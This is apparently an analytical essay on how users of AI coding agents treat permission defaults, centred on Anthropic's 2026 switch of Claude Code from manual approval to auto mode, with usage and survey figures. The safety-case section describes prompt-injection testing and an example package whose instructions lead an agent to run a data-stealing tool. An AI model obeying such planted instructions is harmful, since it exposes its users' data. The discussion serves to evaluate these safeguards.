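| Procrastination | Holds weakly | People who want to read about the modes first | Many switch once they have to answer |
| Switching effort | Holds weakly | People who can't find the setting | More leave when the prompt offers a looser mode |
| Staying effort | Erodes | Heavy users | People pick whatever stops the most prompts |
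| Implied endorsement | Holds | New users who can't judge the risk | People leave when the maker changes its advice |
| Reactance | Erodes | People used to controlling their own tools | Departures come in the first days |
| Pressure from the maker | Erodes | Anyone the maker can reach | Departures cluster after offers |

Heavy users see more prompts, so they get more reminders and also spend more effort. Simply counting departures from the default can't separate the effects of reminders and effort. The largest published records come from Anthropic, which sells the agent and was arguing for a new default when it released some of them.

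### Auto-approval and experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers a period when Manual was Claude Code's default. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

Even in the experienced group, more than half of sessions may have involved some manual approval. A daily user who cared only about effort would have changed the default almost immediately, so something else kept many people approving some actions. These users may have approved only a few actions by hand, because someone with a dozen allow-rules might see only one or two prompts in a session.

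Anthropic describes the gradual rise as a steady accumulation of trust. It adds that some users may have been setting up the product the way they wanted, since the default required them to approve each action. Those users would resemble employees who join a pension plan late. The average would also rise gradually if each person switched once, on the day the prompts became too much for them, so a smooth average doesn't mean that anyone's trust grew smoothly.

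The rise could appear without anyone changing a setting. In a hypothetical group of 100 new users, 20 always auto-approve and 80 never do. If all 20 auto-approvers but only 30 of the others are still active at 750 sessions, the share of active users who auto-approve rises from 20% to 40%.

The people who reached 750 sessions were unusual. The figures cover only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them 152 days later, so these users averaged about five or more sessions a day, including weekends. Their higher rate of auto-approval is therefore as consistent with saving effort as with trust. Turning off prompts also makes it easier to run many sessions, which may have helped some of them reach 750. Following the same people from their first session would rule out selection, but it would not separate trust from effort.

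The 20% figure for new users is harder to reconcile with a sticky default. Reactance predicts such early departures from the default, but so does an existing preference. A developer who bypassed permissions in her last job may do the same on her first day with a new account.

Anthropic also found that, among customers who build their own agents on its models, people were involved in some way in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Complex tasks take more steps, so approving every step takes more effort. Anthropic used a model to estimate human involvement, and the estimates tended to be too high.

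### Interruptions

Experienced Claude Code users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn is one stretch of work before the agent finishes or stops. Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that experienced users replace approval of each action with active monitoring, though it notes that they may be doing harder work that needs more input.

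Longer turns alone could explain the rise. In Anthropic's later study of expertise, a request led to about 5 actions in novice sessions and 12 in expert ones. If every action had a 1% chance of provoking an interruption, users would interrupt about 5% of the shorter turns and 11% of the longer ones. Expertise and experience aren't the same, but the comparison suggests that experienced users may not interrupt any more often per action. Users in Manual also have less need to interrupt, because they can refuse the next prompt.

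Most interruptions seem to concern the quality or speed of the work. Anthropic had a model sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32% of cases, users were supplying missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The other common reasons were that users had enough help to continue alone, wanted to take the next step themselves, or had changed their requirements. None of these reasons involves stopping a dangerous command, but together they cover only about two-thirds of cases.

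*SWE-chat* (2026) provides independent records of Claude Code sessions. Users interrupted 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the coding they left to the agent, but they pushed back after about 46% of prompts, usually by sending a correction once the agent had finished. A correction can repair bad code, but it comes too late to prevent a deletion. The records therefore support the idea that people who auto-approve still supervise the work, but they are much weaker evidence that these people still guard against accidents.

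### The August figures

In August 2026, Anthropic published several more figures when it announced that it would change the default. They count different things.

| Figure | What it counts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 97% approved | Permission prompts | How many deserved a refusal |
| 39% rejected | Plans that the agent presented for approval | Whether users objected or just wanted changes |
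| 49.5% | Active command-line users who had made a shell allow-rule by hand | How many prompts the rules removed |
| 62% | Users who had ever bypassed permissions or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command | How many did each, and whether they still do |
| 25% | Interactive sessions that started with permissions bypassed | How many people started them |

Perfectly careful users would also approve 97% of prompts if the other 3% deserved a refusal, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. The evidence for carelessness comes mainly from paid testers, who approved most of the dangerous commands planted in their sessions. Anthropic had reported a 93% approval rate in March, so refusals seem to have fallen from 7% of prompts to 3%. Users may have grown less careful, the agent may have made fewer bad requests, or Anthropic may have changed how it counted.

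The rejected plans are evidence that users don't approve everything. Users readily say no when they are judging whether the agent has understood the task, but a permission prompt interrupts work they have already approved in principle.

Anthropic's figures for hand-made allow-rules are 5% for rules that allow any shell command and another 43% for rules that cover interpreters such as Python. It isn't clear what these are percentages of. If they refer to all active command-line users, nearly everyone who made a rule made one that broad. If they refer only to people with rules, about 24% of users made such a rule. Either way, a large group formally stayed in Manual while giving up much of its protection.

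The share of users with such rules was growing by about one percentage point a week. Inattention alone would not produce growth that fast in an established user base. The broadest rules also stop the most prompts, as expected if people change a default when keeping it takes effort. But people may also write a broad rule because it is easier than writing ten narrow ones, without having decided to let the agent run any Python code.

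"Don't ask again" appears inside the prompt, so its high rate of use could mean that the effort of switching had been holding people back. It could equally reflect pressure from Anthropic, which put the option there. Only a version of the product without the option would show how much it matters. The 62% includes anyone who clicked "don't ask again" even once, for one harmless command, so it does not show that most users had abandoned prompts.

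The 25% is a share of sessions, so people who start many sessions count more. If users who bypass permissions each start three times as many sessions as other users, they need to be only 10% of users to account for a quarter of sessions. This small group would still matter a great deal, because the risk depends on how much the agents do rather than how many people use them.

### Reasons developers give

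Surveys give some idea of why people made the choices seen in usage records. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 98.1% of practitioners said they were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions. Most were also more willing to grant permissions when the agent worked in an isolated environment (82.2%) or had clearly bounded access (81.3%). These are reasonable judgements about harm, but in interviews people also gave reasons unrelated to the agent's action. One person read nothing because they had to deliver something within three hours. Another had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after finding that the requests all looked alike.

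In the survey, 57.0% of respondents said that trust in the tool or its vendor made them more willing to grant a permission. This complicates the prediction about endorsement, because a user who trusts the maker has more reason to follow its cautious default but also more reason to believe that its agent is safe without the prompts. The answers suggest that the second effect is common, though the survey didn't ask about the first.

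In the same survey, 22.4% said they refuse blanket permission and prefer the agent to ask each time. If they stayed in Manual, it would be by preference rather than because of a default effect.

Wu and colleagues surveyed developers in August and September 2026 and published the results in November. They asked what would make developers willing to give agents more autonomy, and sorted 175 answers. They didn't ask why people approve actions without reading them, and they leave that question to later research.

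| What developers wanted from the agent | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Reliable work | 66% |
| A clear account of what it does and why | 35% |
| Limits on what it can reach or do | 34% |
| Ways to undo its mistakes | 19% |

Wu and colleagues found that developers who gave agents more autonomy were no more likely to use any of the safeguards in the survey, though on this account they should have had more of them. These developers also approved actions without close review more often. The stated conditions may describe what people would like more than what leads them to grant more autonomy.

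Half the developers said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Those who found approval requests and other interruptions more demanding were somewhat more likely to say this, but the correlation was weak (0.22).

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a post on Anthropic's product blog, describes similar experiences among customers. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, engineers hated monitoring approval prompts, but the company considered skipping them too dangerous. One engineer there had begun building his own checker to approve the routine 90% of actions and send the rest to a person. At the software company Gusto, an engineer wanted the speed of bypass mode without the risk. He still checks each tool call by hand when a session touches production infrastructure. Anthropic chose these customers to promote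 the product, so their accounts can't establish how common such habits are. But these customers treat the mode as something to change with the task, which a count of starting modes would not capture.

### How the default changed

Anthropic took less than five months to move auto mode from an optional preview to the default.

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 24 March | Auto mode launches as an optional preview on the Team plan |
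| 10 July | All Claude Code users can choose it |
| 7 August | Anthropic announces the new default and stops charging subscribers for the checks |
| 14 August | New sessions on Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans start in auto mode |
| 22 October | Anthropic says most other Claude apps will follow the next week on Pro, Max and Team plans |

Hall (2026), in *PSA*, confirmed that the August change took effect on schedule. What happened to a subscriber depended on what she had done before:

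- If she had never set a default, she got a notice in the product and her new sessions started in auto mode.
- If she had set a different default herself, she might see a one-time prompt asking whether she wanted to switch.
- If her Team administrator had fixed a default, nothing changed.

Anthropic also said that nothing would change for anyone with a "pinned" default, but it did not explain exactly how a pinned default differs from one a user has set.

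The first group probably included many people who had stayed in Manual through inertia and some who had considered the modes and preferred it. Anthropic couldn't use their settings to distinguish between them, because a person who is happy with a default has no reason to set it. People who had expressed a choice received a one-time prompt, which gave them a chance to reconsider. The first group didn't have to answer a question before the new mode took effect.

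Auto mode initially stayed optional for business customers on Claude Enterprise, Anthropic's programming interface (API) and the cloud services that resell its models, so that administrators could review the change. Anthropic planned to extend the default to these customers within about a month. According to *Claude Code 2.0 New Rules* (Ganglani, 2026), auto mode was the default on every Claude Code plan by 23 November. According to Anthropic's documentation in early December, interactive sessions in the terminal and in VS Code start in auto mode from version 2.1.283 onward, regardless of plan, unless another setting overrides this. Older versions do so only on the four subscription plans that switched in August.

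The same documentation still recommends Manual for "sensitive work, unfamiliar code". The maker's advice therefore now depends on the task, while its default doesn't.

### The safety case

Anthropic argued that auto mode was at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts. It relied on the experiment with paid testers, a comparison of flagged real sessions, attacks by Apollo Research, and a test of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page.

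Anthropic paid an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to run 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the three Claude models tested in auto mode. In bypass mode, which has no added safeguards, an average of 0.09% succeeded. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to 2 successes in 2,160 attempts. Because nearly all the attacks failed even without auto mode, the test provides little evidence of how much protection auto mode adds. The test also left out the mode Anthropic was replacing, in which a person approves each action.

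The results for OpenAI's Codex are better evidence that a checking model can help. With GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% of attacks succeeded in Full Access mode and 5.83% in Auto-review. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these figures, so they may already have been out of date.

Willison (2026), who has long warned about prompt injection, accepted that auto mode was better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but he wanted more independent confirmation of the claims about attacks. He described a software package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch files before running its tests, using a tool that secretly steals data. Each step looks like a normal part of the job, so a user in Manual would probably approve it, and Willison couldn't see how any version of auto mode would catch it.

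Anthropic itself says that auto mode doesn't eliminate risk, and recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

### Who went back

Neither Anthropic's announcement nor its documentation gives the number of users who returned to Manual. Users can switch back with a keyboard shortcut for one session or by changing a setting for all sessions, so the effort should deter few people who want to switch.

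A low number of people returning to Manual would be hard to interpret, because inertia also keeps people in a mode that rarely interrupts them. A high number would be stronger evidence of preference, because people would have to remember Manual and want its prompts enough to switch back. As a rough benchmark from the survey by Salerno and colleagues, suppose about 22% of the people Anthropic moved had preferred to be asked each time. If only 5% went back, inertia or persuasion would have to explain why the rest of that group did not.

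The staged rollout allows a better test because, between 14 August and the later extension, subscribers had the new default while business customers still had the old one. In an invented example, Manual's share of sessions falls from 60% to 10% among subscribers and from 60% to 50% among business customers over the same weeks. The 10-point fall among business customers would reflect publicity and the general drift away from prompts, and the additional 40-point fall among subscribers would be an estimate of the default effect.

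Anthropic has the data to make this comparison, but two things would complicate it. Companies often set their employees' modes, so business customers may change modes more slowly than individuals. Anthropic also stopped charging subscribers for the checks on 7 August, a week before the new default, which made auto mode more attractive to the subscribers it was about to move. Any jump between 7 and 13 August would therefore show the combined effect of the price change and the announcement.

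### Agent makers and banks

Manual met some of Willis's four conditions for a slippery default better than others.

One reason to oppose the auto mode default is that Anthropic has a commercial interest in it, since an agent that keeps stopping is less useful and probably sells less. Vorwerck reports that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the old default, and Anthropic says auto mode makes its models for long-running work more practical. But Anthropic first moved subscribers, who pay a set price up to a usage limit. It later moved API customers, who pay per use and would bring in more money from longer sessions. It also gave up charging for the checks. Anthropic seems to have been trying to make its product pleasant to use more than to collect fees, though a pleasant product is also profitable.

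Agent makers can put an option to change the default setting in the approval prompt, which regular users see many times a day. Banks probably contacted few of their customers that often, so agent makers can reach users more easily than banks could.

Of the 115 practitioners Salerno and colleagues surveyed, 73.0% thought they fully understood what their agents were doing, but 62.6% had doubted whether agents were taking the actions they reported. Some developers may also not realise how much a broad allow-rule permits.

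The comparison partly fails on weak preferences, because many developers have firm views about particular actions. In the same research, 61.7% of respondents said they would never give an agent sensitive data, and 56.1% said they would never give it full administrative control of a machine. But developers may have no firm view about modes, because each mode covers hundreds of actions. Someone with a strict rule about passwords can still choose a mode that doesn't enforce it.

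Under these conditions, Manual should have been a fairly slippery default, and the spread of allow-rules suggests that it was. Banks that disliked a regulator's default needed each customer's agreement to get round it, but Anthropic had set Manual itself and could replace it, moving everyone who had never touched the setting. Since August, users who leave the setting alone have been in the mode Anthropic prefers, so the company no longer needs to persuade people one at a time.

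Anthropic also says that auto mode protects people better. Banks made a similar claim when they called overdraft coverage "protection", but customers who kept the default paid much less in fees. Anthropic's evidence suggests that its own claim is true, at least for people who approve prompts without reading them. If this is right, users who move from Manual to auto mode don't lose a protection as overdraft customers did. Moving to bypass mode does remove one, and the August figures show that many sessions already used that mode before the default changed.

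The two cases also differ in who gains or loses from a mistake. A bank earned a fee each time a customer overdrew, whereas an agent's maker earns nothing when the agent deletes a database and may lose a customer. But the maker's contracts limit how much of the loss it bears. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) describes an earlier analysis of nine AI coding tools in which the providers' terms made users responsible for the correctness of the output, however much of the work the agent had done alone. The maker can therefore change who checks the agent's actions without changing who bears the losses from missed mistakes.

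### Administrators and other products

Michael and Roesner found in May and June 2026 that Codex, like Claude, asked the user by default. But Codex's usual preset prompts mainly when the agent wants to leave its sandbox, so keeping that preset should take less effort than staying in Claude Code's Manual mode did. If that effort is the main reason people leave a default, Codex users should keep theirs longer. Usage figures like Anthropic's would show whether they do.

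The ChatGPT chatbot was stricter. Michael and Roesner found no way to turn its approvals off or grant them in advance for actions that had a permission policy. Every user of such a feature has to keep the prompts, so keeping them isn't evidence that users want or read them. In contrast, ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser, offered no permission policies for the browser.

A company administrator can keep a default that the maker has abandoned, which no regulator has done. Claude Code lets administrators set the mode in which everyone's sessions start, or turn auto mode off. Some use these settings to loosen the default. Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, made auto mode the starting mode for all 550 of its employees. This would appear in usage records as a large move to auto mode, although one administrator made the decision. Company settings can also make Manual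 look more popular than it is.

Setting the starting mode doesn't necessarily keep people in it, because Claude Code users can normally change modes during a session. Rules about particular actions are harder to avoid. Rules that forbid an action apply in every mode, including bypass, and no mode auto-approves a tool if an explicit rule requires asking first. Engineers at Nuro and Garner Health who use auto mode for nearly everything still keep a person involved when the agent's work reaches other people. Garner's platform engineering manager set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages, and the Nuro engineer goes back to approving actions himself when the agent reviews a colleague's code.
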